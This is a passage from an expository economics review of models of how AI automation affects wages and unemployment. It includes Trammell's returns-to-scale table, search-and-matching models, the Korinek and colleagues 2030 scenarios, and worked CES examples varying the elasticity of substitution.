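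The proof assumes that workers receive the full value of what they produce. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that this would hold if the owners of AI systems gained overwhelming political power.

### Gradual and abrupt transitions

How painful the change is depends on whether compute or software limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms know how to automate a task long before it pays to do so. They start when the task's wage reaches the cost of the compute, and workers move gradually to tasks that take more compute to replace. Their pay dips temporarily with each move, but total wages across the economy keep rising. By the time firms automate a worker's most demanding task, her pay already equals the cost of replacing her, so it does not suddenly drop.

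If software is the obstacle, firms have enough compute to automate each task as soon as a program can do it, so employment in that task falls at once. When AI learns the last task that a group of workers can do, their pay must drop, because they lose the premium for being the only people able to do it. The fall from one car to three-quarters is an example. Workers whose tasks are still beyond AI can meanwhile earn more than ever.

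Real economies will probably show both patterns, since some tasks need far more compute than others. Thompson and colleagues mainly object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. If progress stays slow, people could remain cheaper than AI at many tasks for decades. The computer-vision research behind Acemoglu's forecast, which they cite as an example, found that this could happen even if AI costs halved every year.

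That evidence is weaker than it looks, because on Aghion and Bunel's figures the estimate of decades would apply to only about a fifth of the vision tasks. The processor figures are old and leave out graphics chips, which run most AI and kept improving for longer. Thompson and colleagues themselves report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

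They also question whether compute can replace every kind of work. More computing can't produce a human athlete's struggle, for example. But they show that this hardly affects growth, because an economy can keep growing if AI does enough of the other work.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Optimists often appeal to the trade principle of comparative advantage. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, applies it to compute. Suppose a certain amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work, so the human doctor keeps her job.

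This proves that some human work remains worth doing as long as compute is limited. But, as Barnett objected, it doesn't prove that the work pays enough to live on. Matching the human doctor's appointment takes a fifth of that compute. That fifth is worth $400 in engineering, so an employer will pay her $200 instead. If compute became so plentiful that the same fifth was worth only $2 in its best remaining use, she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but nobody would pay her more than $2 an appointment.

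Smith replies that compute cannot become worthless in this way, because a richer society will want ever more from it and its value in other uses will rise without limit. In Restrepo's model, which supports neither extreme, the value of a unit of compute settles at a positive constant if there is no further technical progress. Whether the resulting wage covers food and rent depends on how much compute it takes to replace a worker and how much that compute can produce, neither of which follows from the principle of comparative advantage.

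It also doesn't mean that people will have whole fields of work to themselves. In Ricardo's theory of trade, a very large country can make both goods and set their relative price, while a small country specialises in one and must accept that price. In Restrepo's model, AI is like the large country. It does every kind of bottleneck work, including the kinds people do, so the cost of compute sets people's pay.

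Smith claims only that well-paid jobs for everyone are possible, which is weaker than his title suggests. He accepts horses as a counterexample. They were still good at pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but they took up city land and human effort that had become more valuable elsewhere. People could likewise lose out if AI bid up the price of the energy and land they need to live. Smith considers this less likely because compute has its own supply limits. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. His argument holds only as long as the supply of chips stays harder to expand than the supply of energy.

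### When full automation raises or lowers wages

Trammell, whose forum essay on full automation was discussed earlier, sorts the possibilities by two assumptions: whether machines are perfect or merely good substitutes for people, and whether doubling all labour and capital doubles output. The table shows what happens to wages when capital becomes very plentiful and technology that specifically helps workers stays the same.

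| Returns to scale | Good but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant | Rise | Rise or fall |
| Increasing | Rise | Rise |

Wages reliably fall only if machines are perfect substitutes for workers and returns decrease, for example because land is scarce. Trammell thinks many people who expect wages to collapse assume decreasing returns without noticing. A machine that does a person's job for a few cents of electricity makes electricity valuable, but does not by itself make the person less productive.

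Land seems to have little effect on wages at present. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If the share stayed at 5% and all technical progress went into machines, their formula implies that wages would still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people was below 20. With perfect substitutes, a hundredfold increase in output would lower wages by about a fifth. The loss would be much larger if growing scarcity raised land's share, as Barnett's argument requires.

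Wages can rise without limit in Trammell's table but are capped in Restrepo's model, because the two results rest on different assumptions about what machines can do. If machines are imperfect substitutes for people, they never do quite the same work, however many a firm buys. In Restrepo's model, enough compute can do exactly the same work as a person, and firms switch to it once the person costs more.

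If robots are perfect substitutes for workers and returns to scale are constant, the effect on wages depends largely on the cost of robots. In Trammell and Korinek's model, owners can use capital either as robots or as the equipment that both people and robots work with. If robots are expensive, firms start to build them only after wages have risen far enough to justify the cost, so wages do not drop when construction begins. From then on, as in Hoon's model, extra capital no longer raises wages, but better general technology still does. Cheaper robots lower wages. If capital's exponent α in the Cobb-Douglas formula is one-third, a 1% yearly improvement in general technology offsets a 3% yearly increase in the number of robots that a given amount of capital provides.

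The table also assumes only one kind of capital, and Trammell finds that economists tend to forget this. Suppose some firms produce goods with robots alone, and others with people and ordinary tools. When robots improve, owners earn more from them and stop investing in tools for people. If α is again one-third, doubling the productivity of robot-only firms lowers wages by 29%, even with constant returns and no shortage of land. Caselli and Manning's theorem does not rule this out, because the return on capital has doubled. Wages rise only if the technology that helps people improves more than half as fast as the robots.

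Economists cannot tell from past data where wages would settle. Korinek and Suh's model of AGI predicts that they would collapse to a low level, but Trammell and Korinek show that this prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the production function. Several versions fit today's economy equally well but imply different wages once machines become perfect substitutes for labour. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5 today, two versions that match the data exactly can predict wages after full automation that differ by a factor of four.

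## Slow wages and slow job changes: how automation produces unemployment

In most of the models so far, a displaced worker moves straight into another job, perhaps at lower pay. In practice, people spend weeks or months looking for work, and employers who need fewer workers often lay some off instead of cutting everyone's pay. Economists who include both features in models of automation get results ranging from a small gain in employment to an unemployment rate of 15%.

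### Openings, job seekers and hires

The standard account of unemployment is the search-and-matching model, which the economists Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides developed. Each month, some workers quit or lose their jobs and start looking for new ones. Firms post openings, which cost money to advertise and keep open. Some of the job seekers and openings then find each other, and each pair agrees on a wage. A matching function gives the number of hires:

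hires = μ · (job seekers)^α · (openings)^(1−α)

Here μ measures how well the market matches people with jobs. If α is one-half, doubling both job seekers and openings doubles hires, but doubling openings alone raises hires by only 41%, because more firms are competing for the same people.

Unemployment stops changing when as many people leave it as enter it:

unemployment rate = separation rate ÷ (separation rate + job-finding rate)

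Suppose 1% of workers leave their jobs each month and 24% of job seekers find one. Unemployment then settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 24), or 4%. It rises to 7.7% if layoffs raise the share of workers leaving to 2%, or if the share of job seekers finding work falls to 12%. Automation can therefore raise unemployment without any layoffs if firms post fewer openings. Most of these models assume that everyone without a job is looking for one, so a rise in unemployment always means an equal fall in employment.

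### The threat of a robot

In Leduc and Liu's *Robots or Workers?* (2019), firms can fill an opening with a robot instead of a worker. A firm first looks for a worker. If it finds none, it learns the cost of automating the position, which varies randomly across positions. It installs a robot if the cost is low enough, and otherwise keeps the position open for the next quarter. Firms in this model don't dismiss workers to make room for robots.

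A robot can lower wages even when the firm doesn't buy it, because the option to automate strengthens the firm's bargaining position. Suppose a worker would produce $100 a day, and staying at home is worth $60 a day to her in benefits and free time. If the firm has no alternative to hiring her, they have $40 to share, and an equal split gives her a wage of $80. If the firm could instead earn $20 a day by automating the position, they have only $20 to share, and her wage is $70.

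Now business improves, and the worker would produce $110. Without the robot, her wage would rise from $80 to $85. But a robot is also worth more in good times. If the firm could now earn $30 a day from automating, the wage stays at $70.

Because wages rise so little in a boom, firms earn more from each new worker and post more openings, so unemployment falls further. In a slump, the process runs in reverse. Automation therefore makes unemployment swing more widely rather than causing a steady loss of jobs. The option to automate also encourages firms to create positions, because a firm can profit from an opening even if it finds no suitable worker. Leduc and Liu think the threat of automation helps explain why American wages grew slowly after the Great Recession even though unemployment was historically low. The published version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*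 (2024), applies the same mechanism to the older puzzle of why unemployment and openings fluctuate far more than wages do.

Leduc and Liu fitted the 2019 model to American data from 1964 to 2018. Changes in automation technology account for 22% of the variation in unemployment and 72% of the variation in productivity growth, but only 0.4% of the variation in wage growth. These shares are uncertain because the data cover only unemployment, openings, wages and productivity, with no count of robots. Anything else that raised productivity without raising wages could therefore be counted as automation. A Progress.org summary of the research describes more direct evidence from 15 American industries. When computers became cheaper, openings rose more and unemployment fell more in the industries with the most scope for automation, as the model predicts, though the statistical support is modest.

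### When machines catch up with workers

In the model in *Looking ahead at the effects of automation in an economy* (Guimarães and Gil, 2019), firms can replace workers they already employ. A firm with a new task chooses between a worker and a machine. If it hires a worker, her advantage over the machine may change later, and if that advantage shrinks enough, the firm dismisses her and automates the task.

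Better machines then lead more firms to dismiss workers, but they also lead more firms to start up and hire, because firms expect higher profits once they can automate. Guimarães and Gil give the example of Uber, which counted self-driving cars as part of its value in its prospectus for investors while it was still recruiting drivers.

The balance depends on how often workers' advantage changes. The table shows the long-run effect of a 1% rise in the productivity of machines.

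| Monthly chance that a worker's advantage changes | Job-finding rate | Job-loss rate | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.8% | 0% | +0.2% |
| 1% | +0.8% | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| 5% | +0.8% | +1.7% | −0.2% |
| 15% | +1.3% | +13.0% | −2.5% |

Guimarães and Gil start from an employment rate of 78% among people of prime working age. In the last row it falls to 76%, a large drop for such a small improvement in machines. The loss grows to 6.6% if most workers have only a slight advantage over machines, and shrinks to about 0.3% if customers see human work and machine work as different products. Nobody has measured the monthly chance in the first column, so we cannot tell which row describes the economy. But the model shows that a period in which automation added jobs is weak evidence about a future in which machines catch up faster.

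When more firms start up, workers become harder to find and can bargain for higher pay. Higher pay discourages hiring and gives firms another reason to automate. If Guimarães and Gil stop wages from responding, employment rises in every row of the table, by 0.7% in the last one. Slow wage adjustment therefore raises employment when automation would otherwise push pay up, but lowers it when automation would push pay down.

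All workers are alike in that model. *Technological unemployment revisited* (Cords and Prettner, 2022) separates low-skilled workers, whom industrial robots can replace easily, from high-skilled workers, who are harder for robots to replace. An earlier version from 2018 treats robots as perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers. As firms install robots, low-skilled workers find fewer openings per job seeker, so their unemployment rises and their pay falls. High-skilled workers see lower unemployment and higher pay.

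The effect on total employment depends partly on the share of the workforce that is low-skilled. Suppose unemployment rises from 6% to 9% among the low-skilled and falls from 3% to 2% among the high-skilled. If 40% of the workforce is low-skilled, total unemployment rises from 4.2% to 4.8%. If only 20% is low-skilled, total unemployment falls from 3.6% to 3.4%.

Automation may also make firms choosier about whom they hire. *Automation, Globalization and Vanishing Jobs* (2020) assumes that firms get more out of automation when their workers suit the job well. Firms then have a reason to wait for the right person, so unemployed people search for longer. The paper reports support for this in data on 92 occupations in 13 European countries.

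### Why firms keep workers when robots are cheaper

Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, assume that robots can do a task as well as people and at a lower running cost. Some workers still keep their jobs, because firms can hire and dismiss people faster than they can install and remove robots. A firm whose sales go up and down buys robots for the steady part of its work and hires people for the peaks.

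Suppose a robot costs $30,000 a year whether it is busy or idle, and a worker costs $50,000 a year. For work that lasts all year, the robot is cheaper. For a three-month rush, the worker costs $12,500, while the robot still costs $30,000. But if hiring and later dismissing the worker costs another $20,000, the total is $32,500, and the firm buys the robot.

In Fornino and Manera's simulations, hiring and firing costs can therefore eliminate most human work on the task. If the purchase price of robots suddenly drops to zero, these costs slow job losses for about ten years but leave fewer people employed in the end. If the price falls gradually and firms expect this, those with high hiring and firing costs start to replace workers earlier than others. Both simulations hold wages fixed and use illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

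For their main results, Fornino and Manera leave out hiring and firing costs and match the model to data on robots in American manufacturing. The purchase price of a robot has little effect on employment because it is a small part of the total cost. A spot-welding robot for a car plant cost $33,000 in 2014, but programming, installation, safety barriers and other set-up costs added $100,000. In the model, a 70% fall in the purchase price lowers manufacturing employment by 0.11%, and a 70% fall in set-up costs lowers it by about 1%. If workers' productivity relative to robots fell by 70%, about 20% of the jobs would disappear. The remaining jobs would also be less secure, because firms would hire people in short bursts.

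Factory workers have some protection from automation because robot arms are slow to install and hard to reuse elsewhere. Office workers have much less of this advantage in flexibility, because a firm can rent AI software by the hour and stop paying when the rush is over.

### A model of AI and unemployment up to 2030

The fullest recent model combines tasks, capital and job search. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use it to work out three scenarios for the United States, which they present as illustrations, without probabilities. These scenarios are the source of the most recent productivity estimates in the MIT Stone Center's comparison. The paper was published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, a company with a commercial interest in how people see the effects of AI.

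The model divides American workers into two groups. The first, 62.4% of workers, has cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI affects tasks only in this group. The other 37.6% have all other occupations, such as construction worker and electrician. The split is crude, since it puts nurses and teachers in the same group as programmers.

| Input, value for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
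|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of those cases in which AI is in use | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain in each case | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of job search outside a worker's own group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
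| Share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Elasticity of capital supply (ε) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wage rigidity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The search weight measures how hard it is to change occupation. At a weight of 0.17, an hour that an office worker spends looking for manual work is worth as much as ten minutes spent looking for another office job. This value fits American data from 2010 to 2019, when about one in seven people who found work changed occupational group. It does not capture the large differences within the cognitive group, where unemployed sales and office workers take a job outside the group 28% of the time, but managers and professionals only 10%.

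With a wage rigidity of 0.5, wages for cognitive work move halfway each year from their current level to the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job.

Data on current AI use support the starting point but not the values for 2030. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and was in use in about 10% of those cases, or 1.4% of all work. In the substantial scenario, this share rises to 12% in three and a half years.

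### How many people have to change occupation

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks and is used in 40% of the instances of those tasks; multiplying the two gives the 12%. Korinek and colleagues use "instance" to mean a single performance of a task, such as the review of one contract.

AI replaces a person in three-quarters of these instances, or 9% of the total. New tasks make up for a quarter of that loss, so people lose 6.75% of their work. In the rest, 3% of the total, AI helps a person work faster. The model uses logarithms, so the 57% gain becomes 0.45. With σ at 0.5, cheaper work attracts enough extra demand to absorb half of the time saved. The other half frees about 0.7% of all workers (3% × 0.45 × 0.5).

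Together, these two effects free about 7.4 of every 100 workers from their current work. These workers spread out over all the remaining work, 37.6% of which is in the other occupations, so 2.8 of them have to move there. That is 4.5% of the 62.4 workers who started in cognitive jobs. The exact formula, which also accounts for the size of the changes, gives 4.8%.

These moves would happen if changing occupation were easy. Unemployment arises because they take time. Each month, firms in cognitive occupations that have more staff than they want at current pay don't replace workers who quit, and they lay off the rest of the surplus. Growing occupations advertise for only part of the staff they lack, and people who lost cognitive jobs are slow to find those openings. In the substantial scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, 2.5 of every 100 workers leave cognitive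 occupations between 2026 and 2030. By 2030, 1.8 of them have moved to the other group of occupations, and 0.7 have yet to move.

### Results of the three scenarios

The table shows the position at the start of 2030. Output and wages are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (GDP) | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
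| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

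Korinek and colleagues don't calculate an employment rate, but their scenarios imply one if the participation rate stays at November's 61.8%. The employment rate would be 59.5% without AI, 59.4% in the modest scenario, 59.0% in the substantial one and 54.4% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario thus lowers the rate by about five percentage points, or 14 million jobs. For comparison, the annual unemployment rate peaked just below 10% after the 2008 financial crisis.

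In the extreme scenario, workers' total income barely changes, because their share of GDP falls by a quarter while GDP grows by a third. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher than it would be without AI. Workers outside cognitive occupations do very well, because their tasks have become the bottleneck and few people have moved into their occupations to compete with them.

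In the long run, everyone in the model earns the same wage and unemployment is back to normal. People in the model are out of work in 2030 because AI has spread faster than they can change jobs, so the same amount of automation over 20 years would cause much less unemployment. Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, and Korinek and colleagues conclude that today's data cannot rule out any of them.

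They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect from AI and ran the answers through the model. The median respondent expects AI to match professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of the work it can do. The median result is 4.6% unemployment, the same as in the substantial scenario. This result reflects public opinion and does not make that scenario more likely.

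### Changing the supply of capital

As in Moll and colleagues' model, workers keep less of the gain from automation if it raises the rental price of capital. Here, each 1% rise in that price lowers the average wage by two-thirds of a percent.

| Elasticity of capital supply (ε) | Average wage, substantial | Labour share, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labour share, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
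| 1 | −1.6% | 55.1% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3 | +2.1% | 56.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6 | +3.7% | 56.5% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Infinite | +5.6% | 57.0% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

In the last row, the rental price cannot rise, so the average wage must rise, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem. In the first row, the average wage falls in both scenarios, although GDP grows by 6.4% and 21.3%. The number of people who need to change occupation is the same in every row because its formula does not include the price of capital. The supply of capital therefore mainly affects what people earn, and has much less effect on how many have to look for new work.

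Korinek and colleagues' choice of three is favourable to workers, and they accept that it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that automated office work needs mostly computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year or two.

However, both scenarios require a very large amount of new capital. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP. By 2030, the substantial scenario has 13.8% more capital than there would be without AI, which is worth about half a year of GDP. The extreme scenario has 56.3% more, worth almost two years of GDP. Firms would have to build most of this extra capital after mid-2026, which is hard to believe in the extreme scenario. The extreme scenario's results with a lower elasticity, in which the average wage falls, therefore deserve at least as much attention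 as its main results.

Workers can also lose income when the technology is less advanced. Korinek and colleagues combine the AI of the substantial scenario with an elasticity of one and three assumptions from the extreme scenario: 90% automation, no new tasks and slower job changes. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but workers' total income is about 7% lower. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of automation "so-so".

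### Changing the speed of wages

How fast pay adjusts affects employment more than any other assumption Korinek and colleagues test. All the rows below describe the extreme scenario, with the same AI and the same elasticity of capital supply.

| Wage rigidity | Time to close half the gap | Wage in cognitive occupations | Wage in other occupations | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
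|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 year | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 years | −2.9% | +25.8% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 0.9 | about 7 years | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

If pay adjusts at once, nearly all cognitive workers keep their jobs but take a very large pay cut. If pay hardly adjusts, a quarter of them are out of work, while the rest keep their jobs at the same pay. With participation at 61.8%, the employment rate falls from 59.9% in the first row to 52.4% in the last. The assumption about how fast pay adjusts matters much less in the substantial scenario, where total unemployment rises only from 4.6% to 5.2% as rigidity increases from 0.5 to 0.9.

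The average wage is a poor measure of workers' welfare here because it counts only people who have a job. It is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI when wages are flexible and 11.9% higher when they are most rigid, even though unemployment is almost five times as high in the second case.

Economists have not agreed on a value for wage rigidity. Employers usually reset the pay of existing staff about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests a value near 0.9, but the pay of new hires follows productivity closely. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 because they expect resistance to pay cuts to weaken when a shock is large, visible and permanent, and they note that cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. If they are wrong, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be closer to 15% than to 12%.

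The model fixes the size of the labour force, so the flexible case assumes that everyone keeps working or looking for work even if cognitive jobs pay 42% less than they would have without AI. Some people would probably retire early or stay at home instead, which would lower the employment rate without raising unemployment.

### Robots, skills and research

Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robots that do physical work, which is largely why their model stops in 2030. People who lose office jobs in the model can always look for work in growing occupations that AI does not affect. If robots could wire houses and stock shelves by 2030, much of the demand for workers in those occupations would disappear, and so would the 34% pay rise in the extreme scenario.

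The model also ignores differences between workers in the same group. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, but studies of layoffs find that people who return to work typically earn 10% to 20% less, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. The model's wage figures therefore understate the cost of losing a job.

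Faster research adds almost nothing to output by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because research still needs physical work and new ideas do not improve the AI itself. Anthropic reports that more than one economist who read a draft thought this underestimates how much AI could speed up technical progress. Faster progress could raise output, but it could also cause job losses sooner.

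Other reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink. They must shrink in the model because its tasks are complements, but in reality some could grow if lower prices raised sales enough.

### When layoffs reduce demand

The unemployment figures from Korinek and colleagues cover only the people whom AI displaces directly and who have not yet found other work. They exclude the further job losses that occur when displaced workers spend less. For example, a laid-off analyst stops eating out, and the restaurant dismisses a waiter, who then spends less too.

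The size of the effect depends on how much less owners spend out of the gains than workers spent out of their wages, and on how much further spending falls when firms lose sales. As a rough example, suppose firms replace a million workers who earned $100,000 each. The workers lose $100 billion a year, of which they used to spend $90 billion. The firms and their AI suppliers gain the $100 billion, and their owners spend or invest $60 billion of it. Total spending falls by $30 billion at first. If each dollar of lost sales leads to another 50 cents of lost spending in the next round, the total loss reaches $60 billion. At $150,000 of output per worker, that eliminates 400,000 jobs on top of the original million.

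If the owners spend or invest $90 billion instead, total spending does not fall and there are no further job losses. Central banks can also support spending by cutting interest rates, and lower prices leave customers with more money for other things.

The model also leaves out the extra demand created by building data centres, and several reviewers asked Anthropic to say so more clearly. While it lasts, heavy spending on construction can hide the effect of layoffs on the rest of the economy. The danger for employment is greatest if construction slows while firms are still replacing workers, because construction spending and workers' spending would then fall together.

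## How far the answer depends on substitution across tasks

Korinek and colleagues set σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks, at 0.5 in all three of their scenarios. They vary the supply of capital and how quickly wages adjust, but not σ. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, while *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses 1 in its main model and covers other values in an appendix. Running one small model economy with several values of σ shows how much the results depend on it.

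### One economy, three values of σ

In this economy, machines do a share I of all tasks and people do the rest:

Y = [ I^(1/σ) · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−I)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

There is one worker, so L = 1, and K is the number of machines. A machine does as much as a person at any task it can do. The machines are divided evenly among the tasks they do, and the worker's time is divided evenly among the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a formula of this form from a more general task model, in which the weights also depend on who does which tasks. When σ is one, the formula becomes Y = (K/I)^I · (L/(1−I))^(1−I).

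The wage is the output that one more worker adds, and the return is the output that one more machine adds:

wage = [(1−I) · Y/L]^(1/σ)

return = [I · Y/K]^(1/σ)

Everyone keeps a job in these calculations, so weaker demand for workers shows up only in pay.

Suppose machines do half of all tasks, and their number grows from one to ten. At the start, output is 2, the wage and the return are both 1, and the labour share is 50%, whatever the value of σ. With ten machines, the results diverge:

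| σ | Output | Wage | Labour share | Return on a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 50% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 24% | 0.66 |

Pay rises in every row, and by almost the same amount whether σ is 0.5 or 1. The labour share varies far more, as the share of spending on brake-fitting did in the car plant.

The outcome in the top row is hard to reach through saving alone, because the return on a machine falls by 97%. Ten machines together would earn about a third of what one machine earned before. Savers would buy the extra machines only if the price of a machine had fallen to about a thirtieth of its earlier level.

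### When machines learn new tasks

More machines at the same tasks are good for workers in this economy. The result is less clear if machines learn new tasks, so that I rises from 30% to 50%. With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ [I²/K + (1−I)²/L], and the whole calculation fits in a table:

| | I | K | Output | Wage | Return | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 1 | 1 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) = 1.724 | (0.7 × 1.724)² = 1.457 | 0.27 | 84% |
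| Machines learn the tasks | 50% | 1 | 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2 | (0.5 × 2)² = 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Owners add machines | 50% | 2.87 | 1 ÷ (0.087 + 0.25) = 2.966 | (0.5 × 2.966)² = 2.199 | 0.27 | 74% |

In the second row, output rises by 16% but the wage falls by 31%. The single machine now has to cover half of all tasks instead of 30%, while people are concentrated in the other half. As a result, human work is no longer scarcer than machine work. Jones and Tonetti call spreading machines over more tasks "capital depletion", and use it to explain why the measured effectiveness of American capital fell by 1.0% a year between 1950 and 2023, while that of labour rose by 2.3%.

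The return on a machine almost quadruples, which gives owners a reason to build more. If they build until the return is back to 0.27, the wage ends 51% above its starting point.

The same steps with other values of σ give:

| σ | Labour share before | Wage change, K stays at 1 | Extra machines needed to restore the wage | Wage change once the return is back to its old level | Labour share at the end |
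|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | −31% | 52% | +51% | 74% |
| 1 | 70% | −22% | 66% | +40% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | −14% | 73% | +27% | 34% |

In this example, the supply of capital determines whether pay rises or falls, as Caselli and Manning's theorem would suggest. σ affects the size of the change and how income is divided. Once owners have added machines, pay is higher and the labour share lower in every row. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) finds a similar separation in simulations of a larger task model, where the labour share depends strongly on capital per worker and wages respond more to the stock of knowledge.

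### The same test from the same starting point

The comparison in the last table is not quite fair, because the three economies start from different positions. Before automation, an hour of human work costs 5.4 times as much as an hour of machine work when σ is 0.5, but only 1.5 times as much when σ is two. Automating a task therefore saves 82% of its cost in the first economy and 35% in the second. With one machine, the wage also ends at exactly one in all three economies, so the losses differ only because the starting wages were different.

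In a fairer test, every economy starts with a labour share of 60%. Machines then take over tasks that account for 4% of spending and do them 30% more cheaply, as in the earlier example with σ = 1.

| σ | Wage change, fixed capital | Wage change, unchanged return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11.5% | +2.3% |
| 1 | −5.6% | +2.6% |
| 2 | −2.7% | +3.2% |

With enough new capital, σ hardly matters, and its small remaining effect is in the opposite direction. When the cost of capital is constant, the average wage rises with productivity. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the productivity gain from a small wave of automation depends on the cost saving rather than on σ.

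With fixed capital, however, the wage loss is four times as large when σ is 0.5 as when it is 2. Displaced workers have to move into the remaining tasks, and if those tasks are strong complements to the others, customers buy only a little more of their output when it gets cheaper. The hope that scarce human work will hold up wages depends on a low σ, but a low σ also makes wages fall further until capital catches up.

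Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for the elasticity of capital supply above which the average wage rises. With the inputs of their substantial scenario, this threshold is about 1.3 if σ is 0.5, 1.1 if σ is one and 0.7 if σ is two. The size of the cost saving affects the threshold much more than σ does. If AI raised productivity by 10% wherever firms use it, instead of 57%, the threshold with σ at 0.5 would be about nine, three times the elasticity they assume for the economy.

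### Better tools for people

Technology that helps workers do their own tasks, instead of replacing them, can also raise or lower their pay, depending on σ. Suppose one worker and one machine each do half of all tasks, and a new tool doubles what the worker can do in an hour. The worker's pay rises by 71% if σ is two and by 41% if σ is one. If σ is 0.5, pay falls by 11%, because human tasks become so plentiful that their price drops by more than half. Output still rises in that case, but the machine's owner receives more than the entire gain.

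If owners then add machines until the return on capital is back to its old level, pay doubles at every value of σ, so a low σ again hurts workers only while capital is scarce.

Acemoglu and colleagues find a related effect between groups of workers. When tasks are complements, a tool that makes carpenters faster mainly benefits everyone else, because carpentry becomes cheaper and other work becomes relatively scarce. They therefore object to assuming that "augmenting" technology is good for the workers who use it.

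### The output ceiling

When σ is below one, there is a limit to what machines can add while people still do some of the tasks. Even with infinitely many machines, output per worker cannot exceed:

(1−I)^(−1/(1−σ))

An economy in which people do everything by hand produces one unit per worker. The table shows how many times more it could produce at most:

| Share of tasks machines do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
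|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

In the first column, tasks combine in fixed proportions. If machines do half of them, people can spend twice as long on each of the others, so output doubles. With a higher σ, plentiful machine work also makes up for some of the shortage of human work, and if σ is one or more, output has no ceiling.

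As output approaches the ceiling, workers' share of income approaches 100%, so the ceiling is also the highest possible wage. Weak links hold back growth in Jones and Tonetti's model through the same mechanism.

The table also shows that errors in σ matter more as automation advances. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the ceiling by half if machines do 50% of tasks, but makes it almost fourteen times as high if they do 99%. Two values of σ that fit the past about equally well can therefore give very different long-run forecasts.

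But output may stay far below its ceiling. With σ at 0.5 and half of all tasks automated, ten machines per worker bring output to 3.6, close to the limit of 4. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit rises to 100, but ten machines per worker bring output only to 11, and it takes a thousand per worker to reach 93.

The next table shows the wage with ten machines per worker as machines learn more tasks:

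| Share of tasks machines do | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

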